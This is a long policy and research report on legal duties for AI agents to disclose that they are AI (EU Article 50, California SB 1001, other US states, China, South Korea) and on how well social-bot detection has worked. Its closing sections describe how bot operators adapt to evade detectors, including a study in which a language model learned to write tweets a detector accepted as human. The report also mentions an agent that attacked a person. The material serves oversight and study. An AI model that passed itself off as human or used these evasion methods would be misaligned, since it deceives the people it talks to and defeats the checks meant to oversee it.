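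Whether Article 50 applies to the people who wrote the free software depends on what they released. It covers complete AI systems even under an open-source licence, but not open-source tools and components that are not AI systems in themselves. A program that does nothing until someone connects a model looks more like a component, while one that arrives ready to join forums looks more like a system, and its developers would have to build in disclosure. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, by Hacker and Holweg, argues that oversight should shift towards the "orchestration layer", the part of an agent that coordinates its work. Making disclosure the default in that layer would reach many hobbyists at once, although anyone who can edit the software can remove it.

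The hobbyist is not a deployer, because the use is personal, but may be a provider. The definition of a provider includes individuals and covers free systems, and the personal exemption applies only to deployers' duties. A company that builds a chatbot for its own use is also a provider, and a hobbyist who builds and runs an agent is doing much the same thing. On this reading, the hobbyist must make Claire tell people that they are talking to an AI.

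The hobbyist may not count as a provider. A provider acts under its own name or trademark, and the hobbyist's name appears nowhere. The Commission's examples of building a system for one's own use all involve companies or other organisations. It would also be odd to excuse a private person from labelling a deepfake but expose them to a fine over a gardening bot.

Treating the hobbyist as a provider still seems the better reading, because otherwise builders could escape the duty just by staying anonymous. But that reading is uncertain, and until a court decides, possibly nobody is legally required to tell Claire's neighbours about the agent. The law is much clearer for an agent that a company sells as a finished product, but people who want to hide an agent have the most reason to build their own.

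### Enforcement and fines

National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of ordinary products, do most of the enforcement. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus" that amended the Act in July 2026, gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for two groups of systems. The first group is systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions. The second is AI built into very large platforms and search engines. If a shop used OpenAI's own agent in a forum, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI and a national authority would supervise the shop.

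Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation, including a moderator, can complain. National authorities can order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). The AI Office can demand explanations, inspect offices and accept a company's binding promises instead of imposing a penalty. If a company defies its orders, the AI Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

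A breach of Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could face at most €60,000. When setting a fine, authorities must consider how serious the breach was and whether it was deliberate.

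These powers work best against a company with a known address and a product that can be recalled. To act against Claire's operator, an authority would first have to identify them, probably through the forum or the model companies. As with MJ Rathbun, each model company might recognise only part of the agent's work.

### The Code of Practice and the grace period

The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, published in June 2026, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with Article 50(2) and 50(4). It does not cover Article 50(1), so it offers no agreed method for an agent to disclose that it is an AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* leaves companies to choose their own measures for that duty, taking the Guidelines into account. Forkast warns that national authorities may therefore differ in how strictly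 they read the exception for obvious cases.

Authorities will mainly check whether companies that sign the Code follow it, and may take this into account when setting a fine. Companies that don't sign must explain their own methods and can expect more requests for information. The Commission calls signing a "legally certain" way to demonstrate compliance. This is slightly overstated, because the European Parliament and Council say such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption that signatories comply with the Act.

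Article 50(1) had no grace period. Only the marking duty in Article 50(2) had one, which gave providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply. Nobody has to label older posts retroactively, but an operator who publishes a previously written AI text on a matter of public interest must label it if Article 50(4) applies.

### What large platforms owe under the Digital Services Act

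The Digital Services Act (DSA), a separate EU law, places duties on online platforms. Its heaviest duties apply to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the risks their services create, take measures to reduce them and undergo audits.

One such measure is to mark deepfakes prominently and give users an easy way to label their own. According to the Guidelines, this covers realistic fakes made with any technology, not only AI. But it applies only to images, audio and video, so it doesn't cover a written comment from an agent posing as a gardener. A platform could still treat hidden agents as a risk to reduce. Small forums have none of these heavier duties, and a volunteer-run gardening site is very unlikely to reach the 45 million users that would trigger them.

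### Cases so far

No fine or named case under Article 50 appears to have become public in its first four months. The Commission has used other digital laws against risks from generative AI and opened a formal investigation in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). When the AI Office finds a breach, it must publish the decision with the company's name and any penalty. If a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a suspected breach, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

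## What do laws outside the EU require, and have they been enforced?

California has had a bot disclosure law since July 2019. It covers much less than Article 50 of the EU AI Act, and there is no sign that the state has punished anyone under it. A few other US states have since passed broader laws, though nearly all concern selling. China and South Korea regulate AI-generated content instead, and China also requires platforms to check for it.

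### California's bot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) defines a bot as an automated account with virtually no activity that is "the result of a person". An account that an agent runs unattended seems to fit this definition. An operator could argue that everything an agent posts is "the result of" the person who started it, but then hardly any account would count as a bot.

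Running an undisclosed bot is not illegal in itself. A prosecutor has to show that the operator:

- used the bot to communicate with someone in California online
- intended to mislead that person about the account's artificial identity
- did so in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message
- was trying to bring about a sale or influence a vote in an election.

An operator who discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously is not liable. The law doesn't require the operator's name.

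The agent that praises boots for lasting "three winters" would probably break this law, because it hides that it is an AI and makes false claims about the boots to sell them. If it gave only accurate facts under a human name, it would be hard to prove that it was meant to deceive buyers about the boots. The law doesn't cover the bus-lane agent, because no vote is due. It also didn't cover the Zurich accounts on Reddit, because they weren't selling anything or campaigning for anyone.

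The ban applies on any public-facing website, including a forum with two hundred members, although people often describe the law as limited to very large platforms. EFF, which lobbied over the bill, wrote that it targets platforms with at least 10 million monthly US visitors and so does not cover community-run forums. But that figure appears only in the definition of "online platform", a term the law uses only to exempt the platforms' service providers from any duty.

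The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018) describes a March 2018 draft that would have required platforms to let users report bots, respond quickly and send the Attorney General regular reports. The legislature dropped all of these requirements before passing the bill.

### The attempt to widen it

Counsel Stack's *California § 17940* (2026) lists no amendment to the law's definitions since 2018. The most serious attempt to change the law was AB 410, a 2025 bill that would have extended it beyond sales and elections. The bill would have required any bot that a reasonable person could mistake for a human to disclose itself in its first message, answer truthfully if asked whether it was a bot, and never try to mislead anyone about it.

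The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) records that the bill's author agreed to exempt bots with some form of human oversight. The bill would therefore have covered roughly those bots that act without human approval. The duty to disclose would have fallen on the person using the bot, so an operator who told an agent to deny being an AI would have broken the law. Under Article 50(1), the provider is liable instead.

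The bill also proposed a penalty of $1,000 per violation and the repeal of the exemption for platforms, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025). Microsoft supported it, and the Assembly passed it by 77 votes to 2. It then stalled in a committee, and the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) shows it as held there on 29 August 2025. The law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026) doesn't list it among the main AI bills of the session that ended in August 2026.

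California passed a narrower chatbot law in 2026. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) explains that AB 1609 requires businesses with annual revenue above $500 million to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot. The law covers customer service, so it does not apply to a hobbyist's agent in someone else's forum.

### No enforcement found

A web search found no lawsuit, fine or settlement under SB 1001. Such a search could easily miss a warning letter or a private settlement, but after more than seven years it would probably find a major case.

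California's bot disclosure law gave nobody much reason to bring a case. Individuals can't sue under it, according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2019), although the Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the state's general law on unfair competition. Legislators expected enforcement to cost the state only tens of thousands of dollars, which would pay for less than one full-time attorney a year, according to an article published by ABTL (2019), an association of trial lawyers. That attorney would have to find the bot's operator and prove what the operator intended.

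Suppose the boot seller earns $10 a pair and sells 80 more pairs a month by posing as a hiker. A $2,500 fine would outweigh the extra $800 only if the chance of being fined in a given month were above 32%. A court could impose far more by counting each post as a separate violation, but even a large fine is a poor deterrent if nobody ever imposes it.

California may become more active in enforcement. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reported that the Attorney General planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's newer AI laws.

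### Other US states

*P.L. 2019, Chapter 486* (2020) shows that the New Jersey Legislature started from nearly the same text as California and improved it by deleting the requirement of an intent to mislead. A prosecutor therefore needs to show only that someone used a bot to sell or advertise merchandise or real estate, or to seek support in an election, without saying so at the outset. Legislators also redefined a bot as an account whose posts are not "directly generated by a live natural person", which rules out the argument that an agent's posts are really its operator's. Fines are $2,500 for a first offence, $5,000 for a second and $10,000 for each later one. As in California, the law places no duty on platforms.

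The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) prohibits using a chatbot or similar technology in trade with consumers in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think it is human, unless the consumer is clearly told that it is not. The boot seller would need a label in both states even if every claim about the boots were true.

Utah mostly requires disclosure on request. The Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires suppliers who use AI to deal with people in consumer transactions to disclose it if someone clearly and unambiguously asks. "Are you a bot?" would count, but an indirect question such as "Did you really wear these for three winters?" probably would not. People in licensed occupations must disclose AI unprompted in sensitive exchanges such as medical or financial advice. The state can fine suppliers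 up to $2,500 per violation of these rules, unless the AI discloses itself at the start of the interaction and throughout.

Utah also bars a business accused of breaking the state's consumer-protection laws from arguing in its defense that the AI made the false statement. MJ Rathbun's operator, who denied ordering the attack on Shambaugh, was not selling anything, so this rule would not have applied to him. It would apply to a business whose agent invented a product test, even if the business never asked for one.

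Colorado's 2024 AI Act came closer to Article 50, with a general duty to tell consumers when they were interacting with an AI system, unless this was obvious. The state repealed the act in May 2026, weeks before it was due to start (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) replaces it with rules on consequential decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and insurance. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law excludes language systems used only to provide information. It therefore does not apply to an agent chatting in a forum. The law is due to start on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it.

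New York has disclosure laws for AI companions and for advertisements with synthetic performers, neither of which is aimed at agents posting in forums.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws, and several politicians want it to do so for AI. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. EPIC, a privacy group, has contested each federal move since then and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

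Two drafts in Congress would go further. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would pre-empt state laws "related to AI development", in the words of GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Bot laws might survive because they govern how people use software, not how AI is developed. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (September 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws more generally. Even under that draft, SB 1001 might not count as an AI law, because it never mentions AI.

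Neither draft appears to have become law, so the state bot laws remain in effect for now. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast November's midterm elections but thinks the results could bring a federal standard.

### The constitutional problem

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak. A law that makes an operator add "this is a bot" to a message compels speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation told California's legislature in 2025 that requiring disclosure from every bot, rather than only deceptive ones, would serve no significant interest and would be unconstitutional.

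The First Amendment protects anonymous speech in the United States. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets in Ohio against a proposed school tax, some signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio required election leaflets to carry a name and address, and fined her $100. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down that requirement, holding that the state's general interest in informing voters and preventing fraud did not justify it.

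A bot label is less intrusive than the requirement in McIntyre's case because it reveals what is posting, not who is behind it. But enforcing the label can still expose a name. In Lamo and Calo's example, a prosecutor has to identify a local critic to find out whether the account is a bot. This can happen even if the prosecutor never brings a case.

The most useful disclosure, the operator's name, is therefore also the most vulnerable in an American court. Shambaugh needed to know who was operating MJ Rathbun, but a law that made every operator of a political agent publish their name would closely resemble Ohio's leaflet law. A law that let a platform hold the name privately, and release it only on a court's order, would be easier to defend.

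The usual reply to the compelled-speech objection is that courts widely uphold disclosure rules in commerce. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), states can require advertisers to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not too burdensome. A label on the boot seller's agent fits this standard well. The Supreme Court has also upheld some disclosure rules for election advertising, so SB 1001 is confined to commerce and elections, the two areas where such rules are most likely to be upheld.

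The reply is weaker for a general duty to disclose. California's Assembly committee quoted a 2018 appeals-court ruling that disclosure requirements are "routinely upheld", but that case was about a New York rule that charities give the state's attorney general their donor lists. Three years later, the Supreme Court struck down a very similar California rule in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*.

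The committee's better argument was that an autonomous agent's posts may not be anyone's protected speech. It relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion, in a 2024 opinion on social media moderation, that technology may weaken the link between what a system expresses and a human's right to free speech. Conventional software repeats what a programmer wrote, but even the people who build a language model can't fully predict its output. On this view, an operator who gives an agent a five-word instruction has a weak claim that the essay it writes is the operator's own speech.

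This supports limiting the disclosure requirement to unattended posting, as AB 410 did. But the committee accepted that an agent might be so closely tuned to one person's message that restricting it would restrict that person. Someone who carefully teaches an agent their exact case against a bus lane is arguably using it as McIntyre used her leaflets. Courts have had little occasion to decide between these arguments because there is no known enforcement of SB 1001.

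### China and South Korea

China gives forums a much larger role. Its Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require AI service providers to add a visible label, such as a line of text at the start or end of a passage, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Anyone who posts AI-generated content must declare it.

The platform must then check for the hidden label and, if it finds one, mark the post as AI-generated. If there is no hidden label, it must mark the post as possibly AI-generated when the user has declared it, or as suspected when it finds only other traces of AI. A hobbyist who ran a gardening agent on a Chinese forum would have to declare its posts, whereas the same hobbyist's duties under the EU's rules are unclear.

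The scheme suits pictures and video better than forum comments. Text pasted into a comment box normally carries no file metadata, so the platform must rely on operators to declare their agents' posts or guess which posts came from agents. A wrong guess can put a "suspected" label on a human's writing. The labels also apply to content, so they don't tell readers who runs an account. China's internet regulator has penalised apps and accounts over missing labels.

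South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, places duties on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services using it. They must tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI, label what it generates, and clearly mark synthetic media that people could mistake for real. People who only use such a service have no labelling duty. This leaves a gap for forums, because the "user" the company must inform may be the agent's operator, who already knows, rather than the people reading the agent's posts.

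South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate companies and order them to comply. Fines for failing to inform users can reach 30 million won (about $20,000), but the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing any.

| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Who must disclose | Platform's duty | Known enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Deceptive use of a bot to make a sale or influence a vote | Person using the bot | None | None found |
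| New Jersey | Use of a bot in sales, advertising or election campaigning | Person using the bot | None | Not known |
| Maine | Use in trade of a chatbot that could pass for human | Person using the chatbot | None specified | Not known |
| Utah | A customer clearly asks, or a licensed professional uses AI in a sensitive exchange | Supplier or professional | None specified | Not known |
| China | AI-generated content is produced or posted | AI provider and the user who posts | Check posts and label them | Penalties for apps and accounts |
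| South Korea | A business offers generative AI | The business | None for merely hosting posts | Grace period on fines |

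## How well did social-bot detection work before language models?

Most research on detecting social bots used Twitter data from before 2023, when a typical bot followed a script, so its results don't show how well a forum would catch an agent that runs on a language model. But researchers spent years checking these detectors against real people's accounts, and many of the mistakes they found had more to do with how rare bots were and how researchers had chosen their examples than with the bots themselves. Newer detectors can have the same problems.

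The earliest methods were rules of thumb. Some researchers looked for bots by how many tweets an account posted or how similar its posts were, but others disputed these rules, according to the Social Science Research Council. One well-known rule treated 50 tweets a day as a sign of automation, which would miss bots that tweet less and flag people who tweet more, such as a talkative football fan.

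### From labelled accounts to a score

The best-known detector was Botometer, which Indiana University released in May 2014 under the name BotOrNot. Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016), in *BotOrNot*, describe how they built it:

1. They took about 15,000 accounts labelled as bots and 16,000 labelled as human. The bots came from a honeypot study, in which researchers set up decoy accounts and waited for spammers to approach them.
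2. They downloaded up to 200 of each account's recent tweets and up to 100 recent tweets that mentioned it.
3. Software turned this material into more than 1,000 numbers, called features.
4. They used the features and labels to train a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes/no questions, such as whether an account is less than a month old, that ends in a judgement of bot or human.

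To check a new account, Botometer calculated the same features and combined the trees' outputs into a score between 0 and 1. If about 80 out of 100 trees classed the account as a bot, the account would score roughly 0.8.

The features were of six kinds:

| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| User | Age of the account, digits in its name, whether it still has the default picture |
| Friends | Popularity and age of the accounts it exchanges retweets and mentions with |
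| Network | Shape of the web of retweets and mentions around it |
| Timing | Gaps between tweets |
| Content | Length of tweets, proportion of verbs and adjectives |
| Sentiment | How happy or agitated the wording is |

In tests on accounts held back from training, Botometer achieved an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.95. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen human, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Davis and colleagues warned that 0.95 probably overstated Botometer's performance when they wrote, because its training examples were old.

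Turning a score into a bot-or-human label requires picking a threshold and calling every account above it a bot. Botometer's developers advised against this on their website, but many studies did it anyway.

### Where "9 to 15 per cent" came from

*The Rise of Social Bots*, a 2014 review, reported that nobody knew how many bots there were and that estimates varied widely. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) estimated that 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots, a figure Wang and colleagues still cited in 2026.

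The estimate is based on about a tenth of all public tweets, collected over three months from October 2015. It covers about 14 million English-language accounts that had posted at least 200 tweets in total and at least 90 during those months. "Active" therefore means posting roughly once a day or more, and the estimate doesn't cover people who mostly read.

Because the honeypot bots were several years old, the team also needed newer examples. They picked 300 accounts from each tenth of the score range and, with four volunteers, labelled all 3,000 from their profiles. The annotators had examples but no precise instructions, and any two of them agreed about 75% of the time. The original detector's AUC was 0.85 on these accounts, down from 0.95. Retraining the detector on the old and new examples together raised its AUC to 0.94.

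For each version of the detector, the team chose the threshold that classified the most labelled accounts correctly, then counted how many of the 14 million scored above it. The version trained on honeypot bots classified 9% as bots, and the version trained on the newly labelled accounts classified up to 15%. This range shows how much the estimate depended on the training examples and is not a margin of error.

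The error could be large. When the team weighted its results to match the full population, the honeypot version classified 86% of accounts correctly. The 14% it misclassified is more than the 9% it counted as bots. Humans mistaken for bots and bots mistaken for humans partly cancel out in the total, but the method can't show how closely. Varol and colleagues acknowledged that the estimate depended heavily on the definition of a bot, and thought even 15% might be too low because very sophisticated bots could have fooled the annotators.

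Twitter's own estimate in 2014 was between 5% and 8.5%. A survey of the research, *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022), found that most estimates of spam accounts were between 9% and 21%, with an average of about 12.5%.

*The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) lists several more specific claims that other researchers made using Botometer. The Pew Research Center found that automated accounts posted two-thirds of tweets linking to popular websites. Another study attributed 19% of tweets about the 2016 US presidential election to social bots. A third estimated that bots made up 9.9% of the followers of German political parties.

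### From single accounts to groups

Botometer judged each account separately, whereas graph-based detection uses the connections between accounts. Bots can freely follow each other but have more trouble getting real people to follow them back, so relatively few links join a cluster of bots to everyone else. SybilRank, a system from 2012, starts with accounts known to be genuine and passes trust along their links for a limited number of steps. Little trust reaches a cluster that is poorly connected to the genuine accounts, so the accounts there rank as suspicious. Later detectors used neural networks to learn from an account's features and its neighbours' features together. Some fake accounts learned to build normal-looking connections, a weakness of graph-based detection that Varol and colleagues mention.

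*The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) describes almost 1,000 automated accounts that a marketing firm ran for a candidate in a mayoral election in Rome. The accounts used stolen photographs and invented biographies. They had thousands of followers, most of them real people, and some people tried to start conversations with them. The accounts posted a few times a day, mainly quotations, songs and YouTube videos, but whenever the candidate tweeted, all of them retweeted it within minutes.

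Most of these accounts escaped detection. Twitter had left 95% of them running, about the same share as for genuine accounts, although it had suspended 73.5% of a batch of crude fake followers that the researchers had bought. The researchers also paid 247 people to classify accounts from several groups. The participants recognised 91% of the older spambots and 92% of the humans, but only 24% of the newer bots, which included the ones from Rome. Botometer found 21% of the Rome bots. It found 95% of a group that advertised Amazon products, but more than a third of the accounts it flagged in that test were human.

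The method that worked best, "digital DNA", compares accounts with each other. It encodes each account's history as a string of letters, such as T for a tweet, R for a retweet and P for a reply. Three people might produce TTPRTP, RRTPTT and PTRTTR, which have only short runs in common. Accounts under one controller tend to share much longer runs, and the method flags any group whose longest shared run is suspiciously long. On the Rome bots, its precision was 98% and its recall was 97%.

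Group detection rests on the reasoning that a thousand bots with the same job will leave a pattern, however well each one imitates a person. By 2020 many researchers had come to the same view. In a survey of the previous decade, summarised by Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, Cresci described a shift from classifiers trained on single accounts to methods that look for groups, often without labelled examples.

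The comparison somewhat favoured digital DNA, which members of the same team had invented. They had originally identified the bots by looking for behaviour shared across accounts, so a method that does the same was likely to find them. Bots also made up half the accounts in each test, a far higher share than on Twitter. Because group detection relies on similarities between accounts, it could expose forty agents arguing against a bus lane but not one acting alone in a gardening forum. It can also mistake fans or activists who openly coordinate their posts for a botnet.

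### People counted as bots

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested Botometer on accounts that should have been easy to classify. The human accounts included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and many of the bots were identified as bots in their own profiles. Botometer's makers had used some of the accounts to train it. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser collected scores for 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019.

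Botometer separated the bots from American politicians well, with an AUC of 0.93, but its AUC was only 0.77 with German politicians. AUC doesn't account for how rare bots are, so the researchers resampled their data to make 15% of accounts bots and applied the strict threshold of 0.76 used in the study of German parties. Across all their accounts, precision was 59% and recall was 20%. With German politicians as the humans, precision was 24% and recall was 10%, so about three out of four flagged accounts belonged to politicians, and Botometer missed nine out of ten bots.

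The scores were also unstable. Over the three months, 27% of the main group of bots scored above the threshold on at least one day and below it on another. So did 7.4% of the German politicians, but only 0.6% of the American ones. Someone who repeated a study a week later could therefore get a different list of bots.

In May 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the study of German party followers with the same threshold, and Botometer classed 51.8% of them as bots instead of 9.9% (*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, 2022). They inspected 109 of the flagged accounts, spread evenly through the list, and found no bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had tweeted only once. They also found that Botometer gave any new account with a single tweet a score close to the maximum.

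They also obtained a list of supposed bots from a study of tweets about vaccines, and could inspect 121 of the accounts. They found that 116 belonged to people or organisations and showed no sign of automation, including those of a paediatrician in California and a trauma surgeon. The other five were automated but harmless. At least two people were in the study because they had retweeted an appeal containing the word "vaccinations", which sought a blood donor for a sick golden retriever.

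Gallwitz and Kreil also argue that counting accounts above a threshold is circular, because choosing the right threshold requires knowing roughly how common bots are, which is what the study is meant to measure. Among the German followers, lowering the threshold from 0.76 to 0.5 raised the share of accounts classified as bots from 52% to 67%.

The checks found that none of 109 flagged accounts were bots in one study and at most 4% were in the other, which is strong evidence that Botometer's precision was terrible in both. They are weaker evidence for Gallwitz and Kreil's broader conclusion that the best guess for the number of social bots following the German parties is zero. Even if a sample of 109 contains no bots, the true share could be almost 3%, or more than 7,000 of the 270,572 flagged accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil also judged accounts one at a time, as did the paid workers who missed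 most of the newer bots, though they looked much more closely, including at timing and the software behind each tweet. And they didn't examine the accounts that Botometer had classified as human.

### Benchmarks that were too easy

Detectors did badly in use but had excellent results in published tests. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, found that the tests were often easy for reasons unrelated to bots. They trained simple decision trees, with at most four levels of questions, on the standard collections of labelled accounts. On seven of the ten collections where they could make the comparison, these trees came within five percentage points of the best published accuracy.

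In the dataset that Cresci and colleagues released in 2017, checking whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" was enough to tell bots from humans with 98% accuracy. The human accounts came from a project on natural disasters, which had contacted people who tweeted about earthquakes. In another dataset, from 2020, checking only whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy, five points below an advanced neural network. That dataset's builders had started from well-known users and automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

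Such rules don't work elsewhere, since most people have never tweeted about an earthquake. Hays and colleagues therefore trained more powerful classifiers on all but one of the collections and tested them on the remaining one. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of bots and humans classified correctly. Guessing scores 50%. In six of ten tests, the classifiers scored between 52% and 57%. The three clearly better results involved collections that shared accounts or came from the same research groups. The classifiers used only a few basic features, such as numbers of followers and tweets. A detector with more features might have done somewhat better on new collections, but Hays and colleagues think a large improvement is unlikely.

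### What the detectors' builders replied

Botometer's makers suggested that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians who scored above the threshold and found one such account, which automatically posted the politician's Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accept that a version of Botometer released in 2020 performed better overall, but say that several of their criticisms still apply to it.

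Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), a group that includes builders of both Botometer and digital DNA, gave a fuller reply in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. They agree that bot detection is nowhere near solved, and note that researchers in the field had been saying so since 2013. They object that Gallwitz and Kreil condemned the whole field on the evidence of one detector, and that Hays and colleagues tested only classifiers trained on labelled accounts, leaving out the group-based methods that researchers had developed to overcome these weaknesses. These objections fairly narrow both critiques, but they don't make the many studies that relied on Botometer more reliable.

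They also dispute the definition of a bot. Botometer's makers counted partly automated accounts as bots, while Gallwitz and Kreil treated people who cross-posted from other apps as human. That difference could explain a few of the disputed accounts, such as six in the German sample that had posted from mobile games, but not the 116 accounts in the vaccine sample that showed no automation.

Cresci, Yang and colleagues call it unfair to train a very simple rule on one dataset and then compare it with a general-purpose detector on the same dataset. But Hays and colleagues never proposed using such rules, and the comparison shows that a high score on that dataset means little. Cresci, Yang and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that no dataset could be complete, because bots come in batches, each with its own peculiarities, and nobody can take a random sample of bots that are hiding.

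Their best defence is that platforms have removed accounts that researchers identified as malicious bots, and have independently removed others that researchers had already flagged. A detector can be valuable for finding a particular network even if it is very bad at estimating how many bots there are. Both sides recommend checking a sample of its classifications by hand. *Social Bots* (2023), a practical guide for researchers, says the best solution is to label accounts from the community under study and train a new detector on them.

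### When bots are rare

Even a much better detector would struggle where bots are rare. Suppose it is right about 95% of bots and 95% of humans, and a forum runs it on 10,000 accounts:

| | If 10% are bots | If 1% are bots |
|---|---|---|
| Bots in the forum | 1,000 | 100 |
| Bots flagged | 950 | 95 |
| People in the forum | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| People flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Precision | 950 ÷ 1,400 = 68% | 95 ÷ 590 = 16% |

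If 1% of accounts are bots, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of people will flag about five people for every bot it catches.

If the forum in the right-hand column banned every flagged account, it would expel five people for each bot. Labelling the accounts "suspected bot" would be less drastic, but five out of six labels would be false, and readers would soon either ignore them or distrust the wrong people. To reach 95% precision while still catching 95 bots, the detector could flag only five of the 9,900 people, an error rate of about 1 in 2,000.

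Human review of the flagged accounts helps only if the reviewers can recognise bots. If they performed like the paid workers in Cresci and colleagues' experiment, they would wrongly label about 40 of the 495 people as bots. If the bots were of the newer kind, the reviewers would miss most of them and catch only about 22. Nearly two-thirds of the accounts they labelled as bots would therefore belong to people.

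The mistakes also affected some groups more than others. Botometer tended to give high bot scores to newcomers with one post, people who had gone quiet, and organisations whose staff shared an account. Varol and colleagues found that it also gave inflated scores to people who tweeted in several languages, and added a version that ignored language to reduce the problem. A forum that banned accounts based on these scores would lose some of the members it most needs to keep, including beginners and people writing in a second language.

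A score is much safer for deciding which accounts a moderator should review first. The forum can estimate precision by checking a random sample of flagged accounts, without knowing how common bots are. A ban or public label should rest on further evidence, such as forty accounts with identical posting histories.

### After Twitter closed its data

Nearly all of this research depended on Twitter's API, which let outside software download public tweets and profiles for free. Botometer needed it for every score. In 2023 the company, by then called X, ended free access for researchers. Reddit also restricted its free data, and Meta later announced it would close CrowdTangle, a tool for studying Facebook and Instagram. Cresci, Yang and colleagues note that these restrictions barely affect people who run bots, since they can manage accounts directly through phones.

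The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to request data from very large platforms, and TikTok, Meta and Google have set up programmes for this. Cresci, Yang and colleagues describe these programmes as far more limited than the old access, with an opaque and strict application process. Mastodon and Bluesky are more open, but they have fewer users, and researchers lack reliable examples of bots there. Research on Reddit continues, as *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (2026) shows.

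Outsiders can still read public profiles, reanalyse old datasets, and study communities that publish their records, such as Wikipedia, where anyone can see the time and content of almost every edit. On most large platforms, they can't see which accounts the company's own filters have removed, which is also why the precision of Reddit's filters remained unknown after the Zurich experiment. Hays and colleagues point out that platforms keep these systems secret and may have reasons to misstate how many bots they have.

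## How did detection hold up once bots adapted?

Detectors trained on older bots did little better than guessing against bots that had learned to avoid them, and retraining on the new bots restored only part of the lost performance. The wording of posts has become weak evidence of automation because a language model can easily rewrite it. Accounts' group behavior and individual histories have remained more reliable evidence, but mostly for platforms that can see both.

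### Why a trained detector wears out

A trained detector learns only what separated the bots from the people in its examples, such as newer accounts or more repetitive posts. It can fail simply because operators switch to new tools, as they did when language models replaced scripts. It can also fail because bots adapt, changing their behaviour in response to detection. Every suspension gives a bot's operator a clue about what to change.

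If a detector catches 95 of an operator's 100 bots, the operator can learn from the other five which behaviour escapes detection. If the next hundred bots behave like those five, the detector will catch very few of them, even though it would still catch 95% of the original batch. A high score on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch bots whose operators have had time to adapt.

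*Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector against a bot that adapted, using Twitter data. Over four rounds, a language model learned to write tweets that the detector would accept as human, while the researchers kept retraining the detector on the model's earlier tweets. The detector's F1 score against the current bot fell from 0.85 to 0.55. The bots kept their old profiles and followers and changed only their tweets, so adaptation probably caused the fall.

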